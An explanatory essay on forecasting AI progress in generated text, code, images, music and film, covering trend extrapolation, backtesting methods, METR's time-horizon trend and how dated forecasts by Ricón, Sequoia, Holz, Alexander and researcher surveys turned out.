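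Some jumps remain even with a better measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct answers on multiple-choice exams, which can change gradually. The scores still began to rise only after the models' loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random starting point. Even on a continuous measure, the results formed separate clusters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

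Forecasting across domains is difficult because people tend to measure images and code differently. Voters comparing images can give credit for a slightly better picture, but a program that fails one test out of fifty usually counts as a failure. Code can therefore look years behind images when the underlying error rates are similar, and then seem to catch up all at once. Forecasters can anticipate a similar jump in film by counting bad shots, even though a client who needs a faultless film has to wait for it.

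### Texture and composition

A picture can be excellent in some respects and still have mistakes in others. Ricón compared AI images from 2017 and 2022 and saw great progress in texture, resolution and the variety of objects, but little in composition, by which he meant putting the right objects in the right places. He expected the qualities that had improved to keep improving and was more doubtful about the others.

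In one prompt, Ricón asked for a table with a monitor in the centre, a round green speaker on the right, a laptop on the left, and an espresso machine to the left of the laptop. DALL·E 2 left out the espresso machine every time. He suspected that image models rely too much on texture, so a patch of the right colour in roughly the right place is good enough.

The supply of training examples probably contributed to the difference in speed. With 1,000 kinds of object, 1,000 examples are enough to show each one alone, but there are almost a trillion ways to arrange four different objects in a row. No training collection can cover them all, so the model has to learn what "to the left of" means. Ricón proposed making extra examples by generating objects separately, placing them side by side and having a model blend them into one scene.

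His test also counted a picture as a failure unless it matched the whole request. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better than DALL·E 2, and Midjourney V4 did better again, but all of their pictures failed. Composition may have been improving more steadily than it seemed.

Uneven progress can badly distort a forecast based on overall quality. Suppose viewers' scores are the average of texture and composition, each out of 100:

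| Year | Texture | Composition | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 22 | 41 |
| 3 | 80 | 24 | 52 |
| 4 | 95 | 26 | 60.5 |

The overall score has risen by about 10 points a year, and extending that trend gives 91 in year 7. But texture can gain only 5 more points, so if composition keeps improving by 2 points a year, the overall score in year 7 will be 66. At that rate, a publisher who needs a composition score of 80 would have to wait 27 years. Fitting a separate trend to each quality avoids the error in the overall forecast, but the 27-year estimate may be just as wrong, since a weak quality can suddenly start to improve faster.

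### Abilities missing from the list

Erdil makes a broader version of this objection. He thinks extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but poorly for those it can't do at all. His example is a table of AI's abilities that the researcher Andrew Ng published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. The table omitted answering questions, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which had become central by 2025. Someone who extrapolated only the listed abilities would have missed them.

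The example is less convincing for images. GANs had been producing faces since 2014, so a forecaster who followed the research could have put image generation on the list in 2016. Ng's table was also a short guide for business readers, not a full list of what researchers were trying. The example better supports the claim that people overlook abilities while they are still crude than the claim that nobody could have foreseen them.

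To forecast tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil would start from their difficulty, considering how much training data exists, the resources needed to score attempts, and how much computing the human brain uses for the same task. The first two also help explain why images, code and music improve at different speeds. He uses the third to estimate a roughly 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, assuming that the computing needed to discover good enough algorithms is equally likely to fall in any of at least 15 orders of magnitude. That assumption makes the date very uncertain, and the estimate doesn't show whether songs will reach human level before films.

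Ricón's argument gives good reason to doubt that weak qualities will stay weak. He noted, for example, that most image models of 2022 garbled the words in their pictures, while Google's Imagen could sometimes spell them correctly. He credited careful work on how the model follows a request, rather than greater size alone. Catching up can still take years, since most of the models in Linearity's poster test still failed in December 2026.

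Anthropic makes the same case for research judgement, which it considers one of people's main remaining advantages. It took 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models for the next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the work had turned out, compared the AI's suggestion with the person's choice. It rated the AI's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for that of April 2026. This sample favours the AI because it includes only moments when the person had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge rated the AI's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. The increase from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence that AI judgement is improving than that it has reached human level.

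A forecaster can allow for sudden improvement by adding a yearly chance of a breakthrough. In the example of texture and composition, if there is a 15% chance each year that a new method raises composition straight to 80, the probability that the publisher is satisfied within five years is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. The trend alone gives 27 years. The yearly chance is hard to estimate, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

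## Testing a trend forecast on past data

Anyone who estimates the yearly chance of a breakthrough, or decides how far to trust a trend, needs to know how accurate such forecasts have been. A backtest provides some evidence by checking a curve's predictions against past scores that were not used to fit it. A flexible curve can fit old scores closely and still fail this test.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the data at a past date. Remove every system, score and correction that came later.
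2. Fit the curve by a fixed rule.
3. Forecast a later score, with an interval.
4. Compare the forecast with the actual result.
5. Move the freeze date forward and repeat until the data run out.

Suppose listeners preferred AI-generated songs to professional ones in 8% of pairs in 2018, and in 12%, 18%, 25%, 30% and 42% in the next five years. (These numbers are invented.) The forecaster predicts the next year's score by adding the average of the last two yearly changes to the latest score.

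| Data up to | Trend forecast for the next year | No-change forecast | Result | Trend error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 23% | 18% | 25% | 2 points | 7 points |
| 2021 | 31.5% | 25% | 30% | 1.5 points | 5 points |
| 2022 | 36% | 30% | 42% | 6 points | 12 points |

The trend forecasts miss by 3.2 points on average. A naive forecast that repeats the latest score misses by 8 points, so the trend removes 60% of the error. This comparison is needed to judge the 3.2-point error, because the naive forecast might have done just as well if scores had hardly moved for years.

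The result of a test also depends on which naive forecast the trend is compared with. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open-source language models on 12 collections of dated material, including patents and news articles. Using the latest year's score to predict the next one reduced error by about a third compared with using the average of all earlier years. With monthly data the reduction was about a fifth, and every time-series method they tried did better still. The models stayed the same and only the test material changed, so the study doesn't measure AI progress, but it suggests that a trend forecast should have to beat the latest value rather than the historical average, which is easier to beat.

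### Scoring intervals and dates

An 80% interval should contain the result about eight times in ten. Counting hits is not enough, because an interval from 0% to 100% would always contain the result. A common score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better.

In the song example, intervals of 4 points either side of the forecast contain the first two results and miss the third by 2 points. They score 8, 8 and 28, an average of 14.7. Intervals of 7 points either side contain all three results and score 14 each. The wider intervals do slightly better here, but three forecasts are far too few to show which width is better in general.

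For a measure that grows exponentially, it makes more sense to count forecast errors in doublings. If the true time horizon is four hours, forecasts of two hours and eight hours are both off by one doubling.

Crossing dates are harder to score because some crossings have not happened yet. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 predicted that ten crossings would occur in 2025, and only four have occurred by the end of 2026. Scoring just those four would make the forecasts look good, since none can be more than two years late, while the other six might be decades late. A better method is to ask for the probability of a crossing by a fixed date and score the squared error. If the forecaster gave 70%, the score is 0.09 if the crossing happened and 0.49 if it didn't.

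### How hindsight gets into a backtest

A forecaster who runs a backtest in 2026 knows which benchmarks became popular and which trends continued. Suppose there are 20 benchmarks and each independently has a 30% chance of staying close to its trend. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or more than 99.9%. A forecaster who picks that benchmark afterwards will have an impressive backtest, even though nobody could have known in advance which one to pick.

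The bias can also go the other way. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked. A benchmark with ten years of useful scores is therefore unusual, and may come from a domain where progress was slow. The review also lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

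A backtest can also use inputs that forecasters would not have known at the time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) predicts the cost of a technology from how much of it people have produced, and assumes that future production is known. This tests the curve fairly but overstates how accurate forecasters would have been, since they would also have had to predict production. A backtest that uses the actual training compute of later AI systems has the same problem.

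### METR's software trend after nine months

The doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues published in 2025 makes a good test, because later models have scores on nearly the same measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes in the table that METR published in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, so the forecast for it is

60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes.

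The measured horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.1, or 1.1 doublings. At the predicted rate, the horizon would have reached 320 minutes about seven and a half months later than it did. The no-change forecast of 60 minutes was too low by 2.4 doublings, so using the trend cut the error in doublings by a little over half.

Moving the starting date forward gives two more forecasts for the same model:

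| Starting model | Its horizon | Forecast for Opus 4.5 | Trend error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 150 minutes | 1.1 doublings | 2.4 doublings |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 minutes | 254 minutes | 0.3 doublings | 1.4 doublings |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 308 minutes | 0.1 doublings | 0.6 doublings |

Most of the first forecast's error had already appeared by April, when o3 was released and reached 121 minutes, compared with the trend's 71. From o3 onwards, a 207-day doubling time worked quite well. The three forecasts are not independent, because a mistake in measuring Opus 4.5 would affect all of them.

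The 207-day figure also involves a little hindsight because its data include o3. The dataset METR released in March 2025 gave a doubling time of about seven months, which would lower the forecast only slightly, from 150 minutes to 146.

The changes to the measure matter more. For the 2026 table, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. On the old tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes, so the forecast for Opus 4.5 would have been 140 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon on those tasks was 289 minutes, again about twice the forecast, but the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes and so included the forecast. The old tasks therefore give much weaker evidence that the trend had failed. Even in the new set, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest have estimates.

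In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, still 1.7 times the forecast extrapolated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A forecaster who trusted only recent models would have done better. Kwa and colleagues also reported a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024, which gives a forecast of 225 minutes and an error of half a doubling. But they had little confidence in this trend because it was based on only a few models. Choosing it now because it turned out well would be hindsight. A fair backtest would make forecasts from many past dates, once with all the data available at the time and once with only the recent data, and compare the average errors.

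The result is evidence about how long a trend lasts in software and research work, but it doesn't test whether songs or films would follow the same trend.

### Predicting benchmark scores from compute

In an influential earlier backtest, Owen (2024) used results from language models of 36 sizes and 11 designs, whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) explains that he estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, then fitted an S-curve relating loss to benchmark scores. He left the models with the lowest loss out of the fit and used the curve to predict their scores.

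Owen extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute and missed the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, by 6 percentage points. The average error for individual tasks was 18 points. More than half had errors below 10%, but a few had much larger ones. Sudden improvements on single tasks partly cancel out in an average. Overall image quality is probably also easier to forecast than a single skill such as lettering a poster.

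The method also needs scores from models that have made some progress, because, as Epoch AI notes, scores from weak models alone are a poor guide when performance later rises steeply. Owen ordered the models by loss and compute rather than by date, so the errors don't include mistakes in predicting when developers would build the larger models.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using a backtest on 38 language models. They repeatedly added newer models to the data and predicted the next ones. The method they chose for their real forecasts predicts a model's Elo rating for text from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. They did not forecast from compute within a single model family because such forecasts miss improvements in algorithms between families.

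Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best AI agents would score 87% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. The top score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. An error of 6 points is good for a forecast made about a year ahead. They also predicted 54% for agents whose developers had put less effort into tools and prompts. Because the two predictions are so far apart, a forecast of AI performance has to specify how hard people will try to get a good result from the model.

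### What human forecasters expected

Many forecasters combine trends with their own judgement. Their past accuracy is a useful comparison for a forecast based on the trend alone, particularly when they had money or a reputation at stake.

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group set up a forecasting contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the best AI score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but a score of 50.3% was published on the day the question closed. The forecasters missed by 38 points, hardly better than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by 43.

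They also underestimated AI's score on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, predicting 57% when the result was about 68%. Their errors were smaller on two vision tests. AI did somewhat better than they expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat worse at classifying pictures altered to fool it.

MATH was new and only a couple of models had results on it, which explains the miss better than the contest software's limits on how wide some intervals could be. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, for a forecast without such limits, and the score of 50.3% was still at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, four years later. A commenter on Steinhardt's post gives the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Forecasters could have used the early histories of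 other benchmarks to widen their intervals.

*AI forecasting two years in* covers the following year, for which Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. These did much better, with the results falling at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The contest's forecasters, however, had expected AI to score only a little over 50% on MATH by June 2025, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024.

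Forecasters with a strong general record did not do better on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines the forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events of many kinds. On the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, and the superforecasters did so by more, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

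Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI reports the median predictions of 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey, most of whom had some experience in AI. The second column gives the best score when the survey began and, in brackets, the score after OpenAI announced o3.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
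| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts missed by 10 points on average. If we use the o3 scores where available, a no-change forecast would have missed by 30 points. The forecasters' largest error was on Cybench, where they expected too little progress. Some overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they expected them to approach the ceiling quickly.

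The forecasts were less accurate for revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from old data, because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the end-of-2024 figure at about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, so the forecasters also underestimated growth.

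An earlier analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found the opposite pattern. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The direction of the error on one measure is therefore a poor guide to the error on another, which matters when inferring commercial success from a test score.

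### Why errors grow with distance

AI benchmarks have short histories, so it helps to look at other technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many chemicals. They used six years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then moved the six-year window forward and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts.

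They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks last. If a new factory process lowers the cost this year, next year's change starts from the lower cost. Let K be the size of a typical shock, m the number of yearly changes in the data, and τ the number of years to the forecast date. The forecast then has two sources of error:

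- **Future shocks.** There will be τ of them, each with variance K². If they are independent, their variances add up to τK².
- **The estimated average change.** An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². This adds τ²K²/m.

The total variance is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The typical error is the square root of this. The table gives it as a multiple of K, one year's typical shock.

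| Years ahead | From 5 yearly changes | From 15 yearly changes | With the true average known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 4.5 |

Future shocks cause most of the error when a forecast looks ahead much less time than the past data spans, but error in the estimated average yearly change matters more when it looks ahead longer than that span. Suppose a forecaster has six yearly values of an image rating, and a typical yearly shock is 30 points. A forecast five years ahead will typically be wrong by about 95 points. When two models' ratings differ by that much, the higher-rated one wins 63% of comparisons, rather than the 50% expected if they were equally good.

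The real errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that were not independent: better-than-average years tended to follow one another. Using more history reduced the errors, up to the longest period they tested in detail, 16 yearly changes, so old data were still useful for most of these technologies. But in METR's software series, the trend in recent models gave the better forecast for Opus 4.5.

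The technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, which is a reason for caution in extrapolating the fastest domain. The fitted relationship gives a typical shock of about 0.1 for a technology whose log cost fell by 0.1 a year, and about 0.4 for one whose log cost fell by 0.5 a year.

Farmer and Lafond's test also relied on hindsight. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole history. A forecaster partway through that history could not have known which ones to drop. They found some evidence that even the remaining technologies improved more slowly than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

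The number of forecasts also exaggerates the amount of evidence. A technology with 16 years of data yields 55 forecasts from six-year windows, but one unusual year affects many of them. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated cost histories, ran the same backtest on each, and checked whether the real errors were larger than chance would produce.

### Breaks in a trend

A break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, as opposed to a single good or bad year. It can have several causes:

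- **A new method.** Diffusion replaced GANs in image generation.
- **A change in spending or data.** Developers may start buying computing power faster, run short of money, or use up the best human examples.
- **A new training stage.** Language models once learned mainly by predicting text. Developers then added much more reinforcement learning.

The last of these is a common explanation for the faster growth of time horizons since 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 89 days for that period, compared with 196 days since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget.

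Even a temporary break in the trend has a permanent effect. Suppose horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every 7 months. They will have doubled almost seven times in those two years instead of three and a half, so they stay about ten times longer than the old trend implied. Every later crossing date comes two years earlier.

Forecasters notice a break in a trend late. If they average the last five yearly changes, a new rate gets only one-fifth of the weight after one year and takes five years to replace the old rate completely. With a shorter window, they adapt faster but also mistake more random shocks for breaks.

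The choice of measure can also create an apparent break in a trend or hide a real one. METR found a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days with its new tasks and 165 days with its old ones, though most of the models were the same. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* argues that the horizon at 80% reliability rose quickly for a while and then returned to its earlier slope after o3, while the 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown. If so, a forecaster who needs reliable work has more reason to be cautious about the fast trend.

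AI Impacts investigated how often technologies make abrupt jumps. It identified ten historical events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each produced more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. But it collected many of its cases by looking for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so the list can't give a reliable base rate.

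Estimates of how often large jumps occur are too high if they leave out histories without jumps. Suppose someone finds ten large jumps in 40 histories of 100 years each, or one jump per 400 years. If the 40 came from a pool of 400 equally long histories and the other 360 had no jumps, the true rate is one per 4,000 years. These jumps are also much larger than the ones that ruin most AI forecasts. Opus 4.5 was only seven and a half months ahead of the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is not a historic discontinuity, but that lead doubled the result.

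### Backtesting image, video and music ratings

The backtests above cover text models, software and the costs of other technologies. Ratings of generated media need the same test, and Arena's video ratings allow a small one. Extending their rise of about 22 points a month from the September top rating of 1515 gives a forecast of 1560 to 1580 for late November, depending on the day in September. The actual top rating was 1540, so the trend forecast was 20 to 40 points too high, and a forecast of no change was 25 points too low. Assuming the rating scale had not changed, the trend forecast was not clearly better than the no-change forecast in this one case.

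One forecast from two ratings proves very little. For a proper backtest, a forecaster could proceed as follows:

1. Save the votes, or at least complete copies of the table, for every month. Calculate each month's ratings only from votes that people had cast by then.
2. Exclude models with few votes, because ratings in launch week are often too high.
3. At each freeze date, forecast how often the best model six months later will beat the current leader. If the trend is 22 points a month, the expected lead is 132 points and the forecast is a win rate of 68%.
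4. Six months later, compare the forecast with direct votes between the two models.
5. Score a no-change forecast of 50% in the same way, then repeat for every month and for images, video and music separately.

Predicting a win rate between two named models avoids most problems with shifting scales, as long as the older model stays on the site. The forecaster should also keep the prompts and the type of voter the same. If the forecast is about songs, listeners should hear whole songs, because ratings of short clips would only test how well the trend predicts short clips.

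To test whether the trend in one domain helps forecast another, the forecaster would hide the later video ratings, predict them from the image ratings, and compare the errors with those of a forecast from earlier video ratings alone. If the image data don't reduce the error, they add nothing to the forecast. A site could also include a fixed set of professional pictures, clips and songs in its monthly votes, so that later forecasters have a human baseline to test against.

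## How dated forecasts about generated text, images, music and film turned out

A backtest shows how well a curve would have predicted the past. Published forecasts are a stricter test, because the forecaster didn't know the result and can't reword the claim afterwards. Between 2016 and 2023, investors, bloggers and AI researchers put dates on milestones in generated text, code, pictures, music and film. Most relied on judgement and a rough sense of the trend rather than a fitted curve.

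A forecast is *too late* if the event happened before the predicted date, and *too early* if the date passed without it.

### Sequoia's timeline

In 2022 the venture-capital firm Sequoia published a chart of what AI would be able to do with text, code, images and video up to 2030. The accompanying article, Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI*, warns that "2025 and beyond is just a guess". The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) summarizes the chart as a forecast that AI would largely replace or comprehensively complement human work in code, language and images by 2030. That forecast is hard to prove wrong, because it would be confirmed whether an illustrator lost her job to AI or used it to work twice as fast.

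Sequoia Capital supported its forecast by noting that the computing power used to train leading models had grown a million-fold between 2015 and 2020, and that AI had passed human benchmarks in handwriting, speech and image recognition, reading comprehension and language understanding. These benchmarks mostly test how well a system interprets existing material. Sequoia applied the trend to systems that create new material, but gave no evidence that the two abilities improve at the same rate.

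In 2023, Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act Two* listed "Things happened quickly" first among the firm's mistakes. A year earlier, the firm had expected to wait nearly a decade, until about 2031, for intern-level code, Hollywood-quality video and speech that didn't sound mechanical. It now believed all three had arrived or were about to.

The admission fits code best, since by 2025 agents were writing and testing code for long periods without a person. It is less convincing for video, where Sequoia's evidence was a festival of AI films run by the company Runway. A festival shows what filmmakers can make with AI tools, not what a model can make alone. The standard generated clip was still 15 to 30 seconds long in November 2026. Sequoia was probably too pessimistic in 2022 and then overcorrected.

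Whether AI speech counts as human-level depends on the standard used, because a voice can stop sounding mechanical well before it can pass for human. Sequoia cited voices from the company Eleven Labs on TikTok, but judges who graded a survey of AI researchers at around the same time did not accept that AI could read a passage aloud and be indistinguishable from a person.

Sequoia also had investments in the field, and predicting rapid progress helps to attract founders, so its error on the side of caution is more interesting. It placed some other targets much further away, describing Pixar films made from text, rich game worlds generated on request and automatically written memos as part of a dream "multiple decades out".

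### Holz's two dates

In October 2022, The Decoder reported that David Holz, the chief executive of the image-generation company Midjourney, thought AI could produce content in real time at 30 frames per second in as little as two years. He also thought that in ten years, games consoles could generate entire worlds.

Holz's reported forecast sets a demanding speed of 30 frames a second but no minimum picture size or quality. That speed leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. A diffusion model that removes noise in 50 steps would have less than 0.7 milliseconds for each step, while one that needed only four steps would have about 8 milliseconds for each. Developers can therefore reach the target with fewer steps or smaller pictures, as well as with faster chips.

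It also doesn't require that anyone can control the result. A system that takes 10 seconds to make a 10-second clip produces 30 frames a second, but a player who turns left might wait 10 seconds to see what is there. "As little as two years" also sounds more like the earliest plausible date than the most likely one. It is unclear what would have counted as a failure in October 2024.

Holz's forecast about game worlds runs until 2032. In November 2025, World Labs released Marble to the public. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, call it the first commercial "world model" for three-dimensional spaces, though Woodbridge isn't a neutral observer, since his studio had tested it before release. Marble suggests that AI-generated settings were becoming practical seven years before Holz's date, but a game also needs rules, characters and consequences that stay the same when the player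 returns.

### Ricón's predictions for 2026

José Luis Ricón made a more careful set of forecasts in a November 2022 essay on his blog, Nintil. He wrote it to find claims that would surprise him if they turned out wrong. He offered to bet up to $5,000 on each of the first four predictions in this table, and made the fifth in passing.

| Prediction | Main terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No Hollywood-level film from a prompt by 2026 | At least an hour long, shown in cinemas or on a large video service, and well reviewed | Probably right |
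| No complex program written end to end by 2026 | More than 10,000 lines, from a description of perhaps 10 to 20 pages | Wrong, by his own account |
| AI won't write a significant share of the interesting posts and news people read in 2026 | A significant share is 30%, and the prompt can't contain the key points | Nearly impossible to check |
| No serious engineering project before 2026 that people haven't mostly designed by hand | The AI's files must go into production unmodified | Probably right |
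| Legible text in images will be a solved problem by 2026 | None | Depends on "solved" |

Ricón doubted that AI would make a whole film because he expected consistency over time to improve much more slowly than texture. He also tested Codex, OpenAI's programming model. From one request, it wrote a nearly correct Tetris game of about 450 lines. When he asked for the card game Set and explained the rules, Codex produced nothing playable in about six attempts. He concluded that it was less able than a junior engineer.

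In March 2025 Ricón cancelled the software bet. He thought that a tool such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could already do the task from a long enough prompt, or would soon be able to. Nobody seems to have judged an attempt under his exact terms, so the date is his opinion, though it went against his own interest.

Extrapolating a simple trend would have done better here. An increase from 450 lines to 10,000 is 22-fold, or about 4.5 doublings. If the length of program that AI can write doubled every seven months, as METR later found for the length of software tasks, it would reach 10,000 lines in mid-2025. This calculation uses hindsight, and lines of code are a crude measure of difficulty. Still, Ricón's judgement that the gap was too large to close in three years implied much slower growth than METR measured for software tasks.

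Ricón thought code was the one domain where developers could always generate more training material, and he noted that they could use test suites as a training signal. But he considered the step from single functions to something like a compiler "a stretch". Training on tests later became a major reason for progress in programming, and it went further than he had expected.

His film prediction has the most precise terms. A qualifying film needs a Metacritic score above 60 from at least ten reviews, or a Letterboxd score above 3.5 from at least 2,000. It can't be an existing film in a new style, and visual glitches can't count as an artistic choice. The maker may edit lightly, such as by generating ten minutes of video, then four versions of the next ten, and picking the best by hand.

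That last allowance gives a person a larger role as the clips get shorter. An hour-long film requires five choices about what happens next if it is made in ten-minute pieces, but 119 if it is made from 30-second clips. A person who makes 119 such choices is doing much of a director's job. A film made with the clips available in late 2026 could hardly qualify without stretching the idea of light editing, so Ricón was probably right.

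Ricón's engineering prediction also looks right. In late 2025, agents in the Remote Labor Index were still drawing floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch. But he oddly counted even a simple flashlight as "serious", so a single flashlight designed completely by AI would refute him, and nobody tracks whether one exists.

The prediction about posts is harder to check because it depends on what the average reader of his blog finds interesting and whether that reader can tell who wrote a post. Detection software won't settle the question, since it flagged only 3% of the passages from fine-tuned models in the comparison with trained writers.

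Only two of the five models passed Linearity's December 2026 poster test of text in images. The problem is solved only for clients who can choose the right model, since some leading models still fail.

### Scoring Ricón against the markets

Ricón put his chance of losing each bet below 5%. If that chance was exactly 5% and the four bets were independent, he had a 19% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴), so one loss is not strong evidence that he was overconfident.

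He also quoted the prices of prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of a question and the price serves as a probability. At the time, a market gave a Hollywood-level film by 2026 a 32% chance, and another site gave about 30% to AI that could do sophisticated programming. He thought both were too high. If we count the film as not having happened and the programming as having happened, the squared errors are:

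| Question | Market | Ricón, at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Programming | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Ricón did better on film, but he lost more by being confident about software than he gained on film. The comparison is rough, because the programming question on the other site had different terms from his bet. The failure of one film to appear also doesn't show that 32% was a bad forecast, since events with a true chance of 32% fail to happen about two times in three.

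The bets reveal less about what other people believed, because Ricón offered even odds, which appeal only to someone who thinks the event more likely than not. A person who agreed with the market's 32% would have expected to lose an average of $180 by betting $500 on the film. Forecasters could therefore think Ricón badly wrong and still have good reason to decline.

Ricón acknowledged that his arguments only loosely constrained his conclusions. He wrote that, with the same evidence, he could have assumed that better training data would fix composition and predicted Hollywood-level films by 2026.

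### Alexander's bet on complex pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was more optimistic about composition. In 2022 he bet that within three years image generators, given ten attempts, would produce scenes such as the farmer in a cathedral.

Alexander claimed victory after three months, but the argument continued and the bet was settled in his favour only in 2025. The forecast was right about the direction and the deadline, but the date it came true differs by almost three years depending on who judged the pictures. That is a very large uncertainty for a forecaster who wants to use the result as a data point in a trend.

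A sceptic can also accept that Alexander won but still deny that the problem is solved. Suppose a model gets each detail of a scene right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often it would draw the whole scene correctly, and how often at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

| Details in the scene | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | Almost 100% |
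| 10 | 35% | 99% |
| 20 | 12% | 73% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 14% |

This model would easily meet the terms of a bet on scenes with four details, but it would usually fail to draw a crowded market square as requested. Public requests are also a weak test because developers can see them. A general test of composition would use new scenes each time, with more and more objects, and measure how quickly the success rate fell. Ricón proposed this kind of test for other skills, such as arithmetic, arguing that a system that has learned a rule should apply it equally well to long and short problems.

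### What AI researchers expected of novels and songs

Surveys provide the longest series of dated forecasts about creative work. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and she repeated the questions in 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares the median answers and, with the help of judges, grades them using outcomes up to 2023.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Achieved, according to the judges |
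|---|---|---|---|
| An essay for a school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Speech indistinguishable from a person's | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| A song indistinguishable from one by Taylor Swift | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| A song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Not by 2023 |
| A *New York Times* bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |

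In both surveys, the researchers expected AI to produce a hit song before a bestselling novel, but the expected gap shrank from 20 years to 3. A forecaster inferring a date for novels from progress in songs would have added 20 years to the date for songs using the 2016 survey, but only 3 using the survey six years later. The judges had not yet credited AI with either a hit or a bestseller by then, so the expected lag was mostly a matter of opinion, which had changed between the surveys.

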